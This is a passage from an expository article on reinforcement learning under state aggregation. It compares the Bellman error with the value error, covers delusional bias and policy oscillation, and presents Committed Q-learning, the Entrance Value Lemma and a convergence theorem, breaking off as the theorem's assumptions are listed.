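Under strict aggregation, the Bellman risk equals an older loss, the *projected Bellman error*, which Sutton and Barto turn to after rejecting the Bellman error. This loss first replaces the state-by-state gaps with the closest pattern that the features can represent, which under aggregation means averaging the gaps within each feature. Ordinary bootstrapping settles where this error is zero, which is why bootstrapped estimates reached 1 in the corridor. But Geist and colleagues note that the projected error has no general bound on the regret, the guarantee that made the Bellman error attractive, so its success in the corridor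 doesn't mean it will succeed everywhere.

### Experiments with random environments and simulated robots

The corridor and the examples from Sutton and Barto have at most a few kinds of step, and their designers chose them to make a point. In 2016, Geist and colleagues tested the Bellman error as a proxy for the return in 100 randomly generated environments. Each had 30 states and four actions, and every action led to one of two possible next states. A tenth of the states carried a reward between 1 and 2, and the rest had none. The discount factor was 0.99.

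Geist and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting a policy. One directly raised the policy's average value. The other reduced its Bellman residual, which is how much the policy would gain by taking the best action for one step and then continuing as before, averaged over a chosen set of training states. An optimal policy has a residual of zero. The researchers ran each method for 1,000 steps and calculated every gradient exactly from the known environment, so sampling noise couldn't explain the results.

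With training weight spread evenly over the states, both methods reduced the distance from the optimal value, but the direct method was more effective. Under the direct method, that distance often fell while the residual rose, so an observer tracking only the residual would have thought the policy was getting worse.

The residual method worked as well as the direct method only when the training states matched those that the optimal policy visits. Geist and colleagues tested this by starting every episode from a single state and giving the optimal policy's state distribution less and less weight in the training mix. The constant in their regret bound, which measures the mismatch, rose from 1 to 25. The direct method was unaffected, but the residual method got much worse, until its policies were no better than the one it started from. Choosing good training states therefore requires knowing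 roughly where the optimal policy goes, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

This result goes against the theory in the same work by Geist and colleagues. Their bound for the residual grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the only known bound for the direct method grows with the square of that number, and both contain the same mismatch constant. At a discount factor of 0.99, the factors are 100 and 10,000, so the bounds alone make the residual look safer. The experiment doesn't refute either bound, since both are upper limits, but it shows that they are a poor guide to which method will do better.

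The randomly generated states all had different features, and the residual used each policy's exact value, so the experiment doesn't test aggregation or errors in estimated values. It is relevant to the corridor because it shows that reducing a loss may not improve the policy, even if the loss is zero at the correct solution.

In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues tested how well different methods could estimate a policy's values from recorded steps. They used a fully trained policy for each of five simulated bodies that learn to move, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Some recordings came from the policy itself, and others came from noisier versions of it, with noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.5, half of the actions were random and the rest were perturbed.

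*Bellman residual minimisation* adjusts both the current estimate and the next one to close the gap between them. *Fitted Q-evaluation* adjusts only the current estimate, using the next one as a fixed target that is periodically updated, so it is a form of bootstrapping. The humanoid results are typical. In the table, the Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is the mean absolute error divided by the mean true value.

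| Recorded data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In all 25 noisy recordings, five for each body, fitted Q-evaluation had a higher Bellman error but a lower value error than residual minimisation. Its Bellman errors ranged from about 18 to over 2,400, compared with 0.07 to 5.4 for residual minimisation. Its value errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.40, compared with 0.36 to 0.81. The simulators were deterministic, so the need for two draws from the same state could not have caused this result. The networks were also flexible enough to reach a very low Bellman error, so a shortage of features is an unlikely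 explanation.

Part of the explanation is that errors at successive states cancel. The gap at a state is its value error minus the discounted value error at the next state. If every estimate is too high by 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, each gap is only 1. If each estimate is instead off by 1 in a random direction, the typical gap is also about 1, although the estimates are a hundred times more accurate. Errors also cancel in the five-state corridor. At the minimum of its Bellman error, the estimates are too high by 4 at the start and by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the corridor, but no gap exceeds 1 because each is the difference between neighbouring errors.

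Fujimoto and colleagues found an exception: Bellman error and value error correlated strongly within the runs of a single algorithm when the data came from the policy itself. Residual minimisation also gave decent values on such data (first row of the table). Someone who monitors one algorithm on its own experience can therefore learn something from a falling Bellman error, but can't use it to compare algorithms. But in the corridor of 2026, the agent also learns from its own policy's data, with no steps missing, and the lowest Bellman error still leads to the wrong action.

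The experiments with simulated bodies also measure only the values. Fujimoto and colleagues didn't let an agent act on its estimates. Their results show that the Bellman error is a poor stand-in for the value error, but not how a lower Bellman error affects the return, because a lower value error can itself lead to a worse choice, as it does in the corridor.

The other part of their explanation is that the data leave out some steps. Suppose the data contain a step from one state to a second, with no reward, but no step from the second state. If no state ever gives a reward, both true values are 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, an algorithm can estimate the values as 99 and 100, and the Bellman error on the recorded step is exactly zero. Any other pair in the same ratio fits equally well. Residual minimisation can adjust the second estimate freely to remove the error, because the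 data contain no step from that state to constrain it.

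## Accurate values on visited states, wrong values elsewhere

An agent that learns from its own behaviour also has gaps in its data, because its current policy never takes some actions. The value error gives little or no weight to the states those actions lead to, but whether the greedy policy visits those states depends on their values. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives a five-state example in which this mismatch leads the agent to its worst policy. The value error at that policy is exactly zero, whereas in the corridor it can never reach zero.

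### Approximate policy iteration

The loop of evaluation and greedy improvement is called *approximate policy iteration* when the value estimates can't always be exact. In Young and Sutton's version, the agent evaluates each policy by minimising the value error under that policy's on-policy distribution.

If the greedy policy is the same as the one the agent just evaluated, the loop has reached a *fixed point* and nothing changes from then on. Young and Sutton assume that the agent finds the minimum exactly and knows the results of its actions one step ahead, so sampling noise can't explain what goes wrong. Neither can bootstrapping, since the agent fits its estimates to the true values.

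A state that the current policy never visits has no weight in the value error. If it shares a feature with a visited state, it gets that state's value.

### One graph with three orders of rewards

Every episode starts in state A, where the agent goes left or right. Left leads through B and then D, right leads through C and then E, and the episode then ends. The agent's actions after A make no difference. B and E share one feature, C and D share another, and A has its own.

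The three examples differ only in the order of the rewards along each path.

| Example | Rewards on the left path | Rewards on the right path | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 0, −1, +1 | 0, −1, +3 | Switches between left and right forever |
| Two fixed points | 0, +1, −1 | 0, +3, −1 | Settles on left or right, depending on the starting policy |
| Worst case | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +3 | Always settles on left |

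In every example, the left path returns 0 and the right path returns 2, so going left has a regret of 2. The agent can always recognise A, so the features don't prevent it from going right.

Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy goes right. The agent visits C and E in a share $p$ of its episodes, and B and D in the rest. The estimates that minimise the value error are therefore

$$v_{BE} = p\,v(E) + (1-p)\,v(B), \qquad v_{CD} = p\,v(C) + (1-p)\,v(D),$$

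where $v(B)$ and so on are the true values. The step out of A has no reward on either side, so the greedy agent at A compares $v_{BE}$, its estimate for B, with $v_{CD}$, its estimate for C.

In the oscillating example, the true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. An agent that always goes left learns the correct values of B and D. But C has the same feature as D, so going right seems to be worth 1, compared with 0 for left, and the agent switches. It then learns the correct values of C and E. Now B has the same estimate as E, so left seems to be worth 3, compared with 2 for right, and the agent switches back.

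In the example with two fixed points, the values are 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and −1 for E. An agent that goes left sees 0 for left and −1 for right, so it keeps going left. An agent that goes right sees −1 for left and 2 for right, so it keeps going right. With a random starting policy, the agent ends up going left if $p$ is at most ¼ and right otherwise.

### The worst policy with a loss of zero

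In the worst case, the values are 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. Substituting them into the formulas gives

$$v_{BE} = 3p, \qquad v_{CD} = 2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1.$$

Left scores exactly 1 higher for every value of $p$, so the agent switches to left after one round, whatever policy it started with, and stays there.

| Probability of going right | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Value error | Expected return |
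|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The value error is $6p(1-p)$, which is zero for both deterministic policies. An agent that always goes right visits only A, C and E. These states have different features, so it can estimate their values exactly. The same is true of A, B and D for an agent that always goes left. The Bellman error over the visited states is also zero, because exact values satisfy the Bellman equation. The estimates are wrong only on the path the agent doesn't take, where each is off by 3.

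Suppose a designer watches the loss, starting with a policy that goes left or right at random. After one round the agent always goes left. Once it has fitted its values to that policy, the loss has dropped from 1.5 to 0, but the return has also dropped, from 1 to 0. Starting from the best policy doesn't prevent this. The return then falls from 2 to 0, while the loss is zero both before and after the policy changes.

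Subtracting one estimate from the other shows why the return has no influence on the choice:

$$v_{BE} - v_{CD} = (1-p)\,r_{BD} - p\,r_{CE}.$$

Here $r_{BD}$ and $r_{CE}$ are the rewards in the middle of each path. The final rewards cancel, so a designer could raise the last reward on the right from 3 to 1,001 and the agent would still prefer left by 1. Its regret would then be 1,000. More exploration doesn't help, since the agent prefers left at every $p$.

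### Learning from experience

An agent that learns step by step changes its values and policy more gradually than this loop does, so one might expect it to avoid these failures. Young and Sutton tested three such algorithms, running each 30 times on each example. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate for every action and moves it towards the next reward plus the highest estimate available in the next state. The other two were *actor-critic* methods, which keep a separate policy (the actor) and adjust it using a value function (the critic). One critic learned from whole returns and the other by bootstrapping.

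They then trained *deep Q-networks*, neural networks trained by Q-learning on stored past steps. The network received a single number, drawn from a different interval for each state, so no two states looked identical. A network with two hidden units, the nodes between input and output, can divide the number line into only about three regions with separate values. Three regions are enough for the three states on one path, but the order of the intervals then forces the network to treat B like E or C like D.

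| Example | Q-learning | The two actor-critic methods | Deep Q-network with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | Policy and estimates oscillate | Settle on a random mixture of left and right | Estimates nearly tie and the policy oscillates |
| Two fixed points | Ends at either one | End at either one, though some runs with bootstrapping reach neither | Every run ends up going right, many after first approaching left |
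| Worst case | Consistently ends up going left | Consistently end up going left | Usually ends up going left, but 7 of 30 runs oscillate |

In the oscillating example, the random mixture is a fixed point that only a policy with adjustable probabilities can reach. The two estimates are equal when $p$ is ½, which gives an expected return of 1, half the available return. In the worst case, Q-learning moved towards the right path, then switched to the left one as its values became more accurate.

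With four hidden units, the network did well on all three examples, although it learned very slowly in the worst case. A larger network can therefore fix the problem when it can represent every state's value, but Young and Sutton doubt that designers can rely on this. Atari games, a common test for such agents, are much smaller than the networks that play them. The games take up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while a leading agent of the time had over a million parameters, or more than 4,000 kilobytes. Young and Sutton expect agents to face environments far larger than their networks, where the network again has to fit some states at the expense of others. The results with two hidden units support the mechanism but show that it is less predictable in a network. Young and Sutton couldn't tell whether the escape from the worse fixed point was typical of deep Q-networks or a quirk of their setup.

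### Policy oscillation

Researchers had known about the oscillation for much longer. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, explains why it is hard to rule out. Each policy determines its estimates, which determine the next policy. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the loop must eventually settle on one policy or cycle through several.

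His smallest example has two states. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2, and from state 2 it always returns to state 1. Only staying earns a reward. The agent has one adjustable weight $w$, and its value estimates are $w$ for state 1 and $2w$ for state 2. Suppose that the reward is 1, staying almost never fails, and the discount factor is 0.9.

- **If the policy is to move,** the agent never gets a reward, so $w$ is 0. Staying then scores 1 and moving scores 0, so the agent switches to staying.
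- **If the policy is to stay,** $w$ is about 10, which puts the estimate for state 2 at about 20. Staying scores about 1 + 0.9·10 = 10 and moving scores about 0.9·20 = 18, so the agent switches to moving.

While the agent stays in state 1, it rarely visits state 2, so the error there adds little to the loss, even though the estimate is more than twice the true value of 9.

Bertsekas suspects that such cycles badly hurt performance in Tetris, a standard test problem for these methods. With 22 features, methods based on bootstrapping averaged a few thousand points, while a random search over the weights of the same features averaged 600,000 to 900,000. The features could therefore support a far better policy than value fitting had found. This doesn't prove that oscillation was the cause, since value fitting could also have led to a poor policy without any cycle.

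The theory gives another reason to prefer a loop whose policies settle. If the value estimates stay within $\delta$ of the true values in every state, the eventual regret is at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ when the policies cycle and $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ when they settle. At a discount factor of 0.99, these bounds are 19,800$\delta$ and 198$\delta$. Bertsekas notes that the larger bound tends to be pessimistic in practice.

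He also proves that the loop settles under state aggregation if the agent bootstraps and the weights of the states within each feature stay the same for every policy. But a settled policy may still be a bad one. In Young and Sutton's oscillating example, suppose that B and E always count equally, and so do C and D. The bootstrapped estimates must then satisfy

$$v_{BE} = \tfrac12(-1 + v_{CD}) + \tfrac12\cdot 3, \qquad v_{CD} = \tfrac12(-1 + v_{BE}) + \tfrac12\cdot 1,$$

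which gives 4/3 and 2/3. The agent goes left forever and gets 0, whereas the oscillating agent got 2 in every other round. Young and Sutton raise a more general objection, which is that fixed weights tie the agent to one source of experience when it should be learning from its own improving behaviour.

Without bootstrapping, fixed weights don't even guarantee that the loop converges. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the agent fits the true value of each action, weighting all states equally. The agent can move along a chain without penalty or stay where it is and incur one. Each feature covers two states, and the penalty for staying is slightly smaller in one of them, which distorts the average just enough to hide the penalty for staying in the other. In a simulation with 200 states, the loop found the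 best policy in its second round, but its policies then got steadily worse until it alternated between two bad ones.

### Delusional bias

Q-learning has a related problem even when it sees every state. Its targets assume that the agent will take the best action in each next state, but if states share parameters, there may be no single policy that takes all those actions. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call the resulting error *delusional bias* in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

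Their smallest example has four states in a row, and the agent starts in state 1. In each state it can *continue* to the next state or *stop*. Continuing from state 4 ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping in state 1 gives a reward of 0.3, but 10% of the time the agent moves to state 4 instead of ending the episode. All other rewards are 0. The agent has only two adjustable weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, to represent eight action values.

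| State | Estimate for "continue" | Estimate for "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
| 2 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | $-\theta_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | $-\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |

The best plan is to continue all the way and collect 2. But a greedy agent continues from state 2 only if $\theta_1$ is positive and from state 3 only if $\theta_1$ is negative, so no choice of weights produces that plan. The best policy the agent can represent stops in state 1 and continues from state 4 if it lands there. This policy is worth 0.3 + 0.1·2 = 0.5, and the weights −2 and 0.5 produce it.

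Q-learning doesn't find these weights. If $\theta_1$ is negative, continuing from state 3 has a high estimated value, which Q-learning uses as the target for continuing from state 2. Fitting that target requires raising $\theta_1$, which lowers the estimated values of continuing from states 3 and 4. The updates push $\theta_1$ in opposite directions until they balance. For an agent that takes a random action half the time, the weights end up at about −0.235 and 0.279. The estimated value in state 4 is then 0.279 for stopping and 0.235 for continuing, so the greedy policy earns only 0.3 instead of the reward of 2.

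Young and Sutton consider this bias closely related to their own examples, which show that similar failures can happen without bootstrapping. In both cases, the agent uses estimates that don't correspond to any policy it could follow. In the four-state example, Q-learning combines incompatible actions within a single target. In Young and Sutton's graph, the agent compares an estimate fitted under its current policy with one that would change as soon as it switched.

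Lu and colleagues remove the bias by storing several values for each action, each with a record of the choices it assumes. During updates, their algorithm discards combinations of incompatible choices. They prove that this finds the best policy the agent can represent. In a 4×4 grid with four random features, standard methods produced policies with zero value in 9 of 10 trials, while the new method came close to the best possible value. The drawback is the computation needed to check which choices are compatible, which is manageable for estimates that are linear in the features but NP-hard for neural networks.

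In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) replaced the exact check with a penalty that discourages a network from contradicting the choices behind its earlier targets. They took deep Q-networks that had already learned 59 Atari games and retrained only the last layer, so any gain had to come from better use of the existing features. Scores rose by 189% on average, but a few games with enormous gains raise that average. Compared with a fairer baseline, which trained the same number of candidate networks without the penalty, their method gained at least 10% in 16 games and between 1% and 10% in 19, made little difference in 16, and lost more than 1% in 8. They take the gains as evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the bias directly, and a penalty can also improve training for other reasons.

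### Policy gradients as an alternative

A policy-gradient method avoids comparing shared estimates if it adjusts the policy according to the returns that follow. In Young and Sutton's worst case, the expected return is $2p$, so raising $p$ always increases it. A *Monte Carlo policy gradient* estimates this slope from whole episodes, so it moves towards the right path from any starting policy that sometimes goes right. Young and Sutton point out that the best representable policy is always a fixed point of this method, because no small change to that policy can increase the expected return.

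Progress can still be very slow. If the agent computes $p$ from an adjustable preference $\theta$ in the standard way, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the slope with respect to $\theta$ is $2p(1-p)$. This slope is about 25 times smaller at $p = 0.01$ than at $p = 0.5$, because the agent hardly ever goes right and has little to learn from. In other environments, the method can stop at a local optimum. Returns from whole episodes also vary a lot, which is the main reason designers use value estimates.

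Russo shows that policy gradients can have much lower regret than approximate policy iteration under state aggregation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, under any reactive policy, between the values of the same action in two states with the same feature. At any stationary point of a policy gradient, the regret per step is at most $2\varepsilon$. With the same features, approximate policy iteration can have a regret per step of about $\varepsilon/[4(1-\gamma)]$, which is nearly $25\varepsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The guarantee for policy gradients requires every feature to have a nonzero probability of appearing at the start of an episode. A designer can arrange this in a simulator but often not elsewhere, and learning can become very slow if some of these probabilities are small.

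Russo also proves that one kind of policy gradient is equivalent to approximate policy iteration with on-policy weights and small policy changes. Young and Sutton's actor-critic methods also made small changes, but these went in the wrong direction and led to the worst policy because the agents judged an action by the shared estimate for the next state. Russo's agent instead fits the value of each action in the state where it takes that action. At A, these values are 0 for left and 2 for right, and A shares its feature with no other state.

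The Tetris results support direct search more clearly than they support policy gradients. Russo counts an early policy-gradient method among those that scored much higher than approximate policy iteration, but Bertsekas reports that it scored only a few thousand, about the same as the methods that fit values. The scores he reports in the hundreds of thousands came from random search.

Another approach combines policy gradients with deliberate exploration. *PC-PG* (2020) analyses an agent that can take a sure reward of ½ on the left or enter a large branching tree on the right, where its features describe the values poorly. With high probability, the algorithm finds a policy worth almost ½ from a manageable number of samples. This guarantee rules out the kind of mistake seen in the corridor, where the agent gives up a sure reward for an overestimated one, but it doesn't ensure that the agent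 will find a better reward if the tree contains one.

### Larger networks

Large systems often evaluate their latest policy on steps stored from earlier policies. As *MAD-TD* (2024) describes, this requires the value of the action the latest policy would take in each next state. If no earlier policy took that action there, the network extrapolates its value from similar cases, and that estimate becomes part of the target for other states.

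*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) examines states that combine familiar elements in ways absent from the training data. In a simulated roundabout, a trained network gave these states values similar to those of familiar ones, whether or not the agent went on to succeed. Such errors affect both agents that pick the highest-value action and policy-gradient methods that rely on a learned critic. In practice, switching to policy gradients therefore gives less protection than the theory for the Monte Carlo version suggests.

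*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) reports a similar failure in planning problems, where networks learned action values from a teacher's solutions. The networks had a small average error on the teacher's actions, between 0.54 and 2.15 depending on the model. But their estimates for the other available actions differed from the estimate for the teacher's action by only 0.71 to 0.96 on average, so the resulting policies chose almost at random. Lowering the training loss further would not have fixed this, because the loss covered only the teacher's actions. The remedy was to add loss terms that also constrain the values of the other actions.

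Both results concern wrong estimates outside the training data, a problem that also affects reward models learned from human feedback. They make it more plausible that the mechanism behind Young and Sutton's examples operates in large networks, but they are not evidence that a large network will settle on its worst available policy. The 2026 result comes from a single round of supervised training, without the repeated switch between evaluation and improvement that drives the agent to the left path. Supervised training also has fixed targets, whereas the targets in deep reinforcement learning change with the estimates (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

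## Assigning each feature the value of its entrance

Young and Sutton's agent goes wrong because it uses an estimate learned in one state as the value of another. States in the corridor also share an estimate, but setting it to 1, the value of the state where the agent enters, makes every decision correct. Eberhard and colleagues build a definition, a lemma and a learning algorithm on this observation, then work out how far it holds beyond the corridor.

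### Quasi-Markov environments

The *entrance value* of a feature is the average true value of the states in which the agent first enters it. The corridor's entrance value is 1, because the agent always arrives in state 1. The parcel robot always enters Outside at the Street, so Outside has an entrance value of 4. The robot's bootstrapped estimates also settled at 4.

A feature has a single entrance value only if the agent always enters it in the same way. Eberhard and colleagues call an environment *quasi-Markov* if, whenever the agent enters a feature $z$, its state follows a fixed distribution $\sigma_z$ over the states in $z$, regardless of where the agent came from or which action it took. Starting an episode in a feature counts as entering it.

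The name refers to the Markov property, meaning that the present state predicts the future as well as the whole past would. In a quasi-Markov environment, a feature has this property when the agent enters it, but not afterwards. An agent that has moved three steps right in the corridor is closer to the exit than one that has just arrived, although both see the same feature.

The entrance can be a distribution over states. Suppose that entering the five-state corridor puts the agent in state 1 with probability ¾ and in state 4 with probability ¼. The environment is still quasi-Markov, and the corridor's entrance value is ¾·1 + ¼·4 = 1.75. The agent loses 1 by entering and then receives 1.75 on average, so its expected return is 0.75, which is exactly what the look-ahead computes.

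### The Entrance Value Lemma

The Bellman risk had its minimum at the entrance value in the corridor, and the *Entrance Value Lemma* shows that this was no coincidence. To state it, imagine that something redraws the agent's position within its current feature at every step, in proportion to the time the agent spends in each state there. The result is a smaller environment whose states are the features themselves. Its values $\hat v_\pi(z)$ are the estimates that bring the Bellman risk to zero. The lemma covers any quasi-Markov environment in which every policy eventually ends the episode. For every reactive policy $\pi$ in such an environment,

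$$\hat v_\pi(z) = \sum_{x} \sigma_z(x)\, v_\pi(x).$$

The right-hand side is the entrance value, the average of the true values $v_\pi(x)$ weighted by how often the agent enters at $x$.

The proof follows one visit to a feature from entry to exit. If a visit lasts $N$ steps on average, the agent in the smaller environment leaves with probability $1/N$ at each step, so its visits have the same average length. Its expected reward per step is the average over a visit in the original environment, so the expected total reward per visit is also the same, as are the chances of moving on to each of the other features. The two environments could then differ only in the expected return after the agent moves on. In a quasi-Markov environment, the agent's new state follows the next feature's entrance distribution, so its expected return from there is that feature's entrance value. The entrance values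 therefore satisfy the Bellman equations of the smaller environment, which have only one solution because every episode ends.

The corridor with two entrances gives a quick check. A visit lasts five steps from state 1 and two from state 4, or 4.25 on average. The equation for the shared estimate is then

$$v_c = \frac{1}{4.25}\cdot 5 + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{4.25}\Bigr)(-1 + v_c),$$

and its solution is 1.75, as the lemma predicts.

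A policy therefore has the same expected return in both environments, since an episode begins by entering some feature. So the best reactive policies in the original environment are exactly the optimal policies in the smaller one, where the usual step-by-step methods work.

### Why ordinary Q-learning still fails in the corridor

The lemma applies to a fixed policy, but a learning agent has to explore, which changes how far along the corridor it tends to be. In the original corridor, where the left exit gives −1 and going right returns 0, this alone makes ordinary Q-learning choose the wrong exit. Eberhard and colleagues don't give the calculation, but it follows from their update rule.

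Let $p$ be the fraction of right moves made inside the corridor that reach the exit. Q-learning's targets use the highest estimate in the next feature, so if right has the highest estimate in the corridor, that estimate settles where

$$q = p\,k + (1-p)(-1+q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = k + 1 - \frac1p.$$

An agent that never turns back makes $k$ right moves for every exit, so $p$ is $1/k$ and $q$ is 1, the entrance value. Each step back inside the corridor requires an extra right move later, unless the agent leaves on the left, in which case its right moves never lead to an exit on the right. Mixing left and right moves therefore lowers $p$ below $1/k$. With five corridor states, $p = 1/5$ gives an estimate of 1, but $p = 1/8$ gives −2.

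At the start, left scores −1 and right scores $-1 + q$, so the agent quits whenever $q$ is negative. This happens when it makes more than $k + 1$ right moves per exit, only one more than necessary. The table shows the result for five corridor states if the agent picks right with a fixed probability at every corridor step.

| Probability of right in the corridor | Right moves per exit | Corridor estimate | Score for right at the start | Score for left | Greedy choice at the start |
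|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Right |
| 0.9 | 5.48 | 0.52 | −0.48 | −1 | Right |
| 0.8 | 6.22 | −0.22 | −1.22 | −1 | Left |
| 0.5 | 15 | −3 | −4 | −1 | Left |

The formula no longer applies in the last row, where it would give −9, because left now has the higher estimate in the corridor. Going back to the start and quitting looks better than continuing, and the corridor's estimate settles at −3.

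When every state has its own estimate, exploration doesn't have this effect, because Q-learning reaches the same values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. With a shared estimate, the learned value of going right depends on where the agent usually is when it goes right, and an agent that wanders makes the exit look further away than it is.

### Committed Q-learning

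The remedy is to make the agent stick to its choice until it sees something new. Eberhard and colleagues call the resulting algorithm *Committed Q-learning*. Instead of single actions, it chooses among *options*, which are fixed probability distributions over actions, such as "always right" or "right seven times in ten". The designer supplies a finite set of options, and the agent keeps an estimate $Q(z,\omega)$ for each feature $z$ and option $\omega$. The algorithm works as follows:

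1. Set all estimates to 0.
2. Start an episode, observe the first feature and draw an option for it.
3. Draw an action from the current option, take it, and observe the reward $r'$ and the next feature $z'$.
4. Adjust the estimate with step size $\alpha$:
$$Q(z,\omega) \leftarrow Q(z,\omega) + \alpha\bigl[r' + \max_{\omega'} Q(z',\omega') - Q(z,\omega)\bigr].$$
5. If the episode has ended, start a new one and draw a new option.
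6. If the feature has changed, draw an option for the new feature. If it hasn't, keep the current option.
7. Return to step 3.

Ordinary Q-learning differs only in step 6, where it draws again whether or not the feature has changed. The committed agent still updates its estimates at every time step, even when the feature hasn't changed. It loses nothing by committing, because the policy it is looking for assigns one option to each feature and so never switches within a feature.

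In the corridor, a committed agent that draws "right" on entering walks to the exit, so $p$ is exactly $1/k$. If it draws "left", it goes straight back to the start and makes no right moves in the corridor. The estimate for right therefore settles at 1, however often the agent explores.

The difference appears on the first visit. Suppose all estimates in a five-state corridor are 0 and the step size is 0.1. The agent's first move right earns a reward of −1, which lowers the estimate for right to −0.1. The estimate for left is still 0, so an ordinary agent, which usually takes the action with the higher estimate, turns back. That move also earns −1 and lowers the estimate for left, and the agent moves back and forth. A committed agent keeps going right while the estimate for right falls to −0.34, then collects the reward of 5, which raises the estimate to 0.19.

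Eberhard and colleagues compared the two algorithms in original corridors of several lengths, using 1,000 random seeds. The agents usually took the option with the highest estimate and otherwise explored. The exploration rate and the step size both fell from 0.1 at the start to 0.01 after 1,000 steps. Committed Q-learning quickly converged to the best policy, while ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors.

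This is the only experiment in their work, and they designed its environment to show the problem. It confirms that the change in step 6 matters there, but we can learn little from it about how often ordinary Q-learning fails for this reason elsewhere. The evidence for using the algorithm more widely comes from a theorem, which depends on how the agent enters its features.

### Rewiring the entrances

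Many environments are not quasi-Markov. Suppose the agent can recognise the last state of the five-state corridor, so that only states 1 to 4 share a feature. It enters this feature at state 1 if it comes from the start, or at state 4 if it turns back from state 5. The values of these entrances are 1 and 4. The ambiguity does no harm in the original corridor, because right scores higher than left for any estimate between 1 and 4. At the start, right scores at least 0 and left scores −1. At state 5, right scores 5 and turning back scores at most 3.

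Eberhard and colleagues generalise this kind of robustness. A *rewiring* of an environment changes where in a feature the agent arrives and leaves everything else alone:

- Episodes start in each feature with the same probability as before.
- Each action in each state leads to each feature with the same probability as before.
- Movement between states of the same feature doesn't change.
- The new entrance distributions only mix or rearrange the old ones, so the agent never arrives in a state that was not an entrance already.

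An environment is *rewire-robust* if any optimal reactive policy of any rewiring is also optimal in the original.

Their main example has two ordinary states, a and b, and three states, c, d and e, that share a feature. The best policy goes directly from a through b to the goal and earns a total reward of 0. The agent can also enter the states that share the feature, going from a to c or from b to d. The direct path remains best if we change which of c and d the agent reaches, or if its arrival state is drawn from the same mixture in both cases. The environment is therefore rewire-robust, although its entrances differ.

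State e is not an entrance, so no rewiring can send the agent there. A *generalised rewiring* drops the last condition on the list, so it can send the agent to e. Going from a through e to the goal would then return 1 and beat the direct path. The environment therefore fails the stronger requirement of robustness to generalised rewirings.

Whether an environment is rewire-robust depends on its rewards as well as its features. In the corridor with a recognisable last state, for example, leaving at once becomes best if the left exit gives a reward of +1. But if a rewiring took the agent from the start to state 4, going right would return 3, so the best policy would change. A greedy agent needs an estimate below 2 to choose correctly, and the range from 1 to 4 includes numbers on both sides of 2.

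In such a case, the policy that Committed Q-learning produces depends on how the agent explores. Suppose the agent picks left or right with equal probability whenever the feature changes. Then a quarter of its entrances are at state 4, the estimate settles at 1.75, and right scores 0.75, so the agent correctly leaves on the left. If it instead turned back from state 5 nine times out of ten, 45% of its entrances would be at state 4. The estimate would settle at 2.35, right would score 1.35, and the agent would wrongly go right.

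Young and Sutton's worst case is not rewire-robust either. If going left from A led to E instead of B, the left path would return 3, more than the right path's 2. Committing doesn't help the agent in this example, because the feature changes at every step and so the two algorithms are identical. With equal exploration of both paths, the estimates settle at 2 for left and 0 for right, so the agent goes left, which is the worse path.

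### A feature that needs two values

In some environments no estimate is good enough, whichever loss produces it. Eberhard and colleagues give an example with four states. From a, the agent can go right to c or up to b. From b, it can go right to d or up, which ends the episode with no reward. States c and d share a feature $z$. The rest of the episode goes well from c and badly from d, say with returns of +1 and −1.

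The best reactive policy goes right in a and up in b. The greedy agent goes up in b only if $v(z)$ is below 0, and it goes right in a only if $v(z)$ is above the value of b, which is 0. Since $v(z)$ can't be both above and below 0, no loss that assigns one value to each feature can make the greedy policy correct in both states. The same argument rules out using one estimate per feature and action if the agent learns those estimates by looking ahead to the shared feature.

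How much this reduces the agent's return depends on where episodes start. If half of them start in a and half in b, the best reactive policy earns ½ on average. With a positive $v(z)$ and the correct value for b, the agent goes right in both states and averages 0. With a negative $v(z)$, it goes up in both and again gets 0.

If every episode starts in a, as in the original example, the agent never needs to visit b. A positive $v(z)$ combined with a value of 0 for b would then give it the full return. But Q-learning doesn't arrive at that combination. If the agent explores both directions equally, it enters $z$ at c twice as often as at d, so the estimate for $z$ settles at ⅓. Going right from b then appears to be worth ⅓, so the estimate for b also rises to ⅓. Right and up now tie in a, and an agent that breaks the tie by going up continues to d and gets −1.

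### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Eberhard and colleagues has two parts. The estimates of Committed Q-learning converge with probability 1 if the following assumptions hold:

- Every reactive policy eventually ends the episode from every state.
- The agent keeps a positive probability of choosing each option in each feature.
- The step size at time $t$ is $\tau_1/(t+\tau_2)$ for some positive constants $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$.

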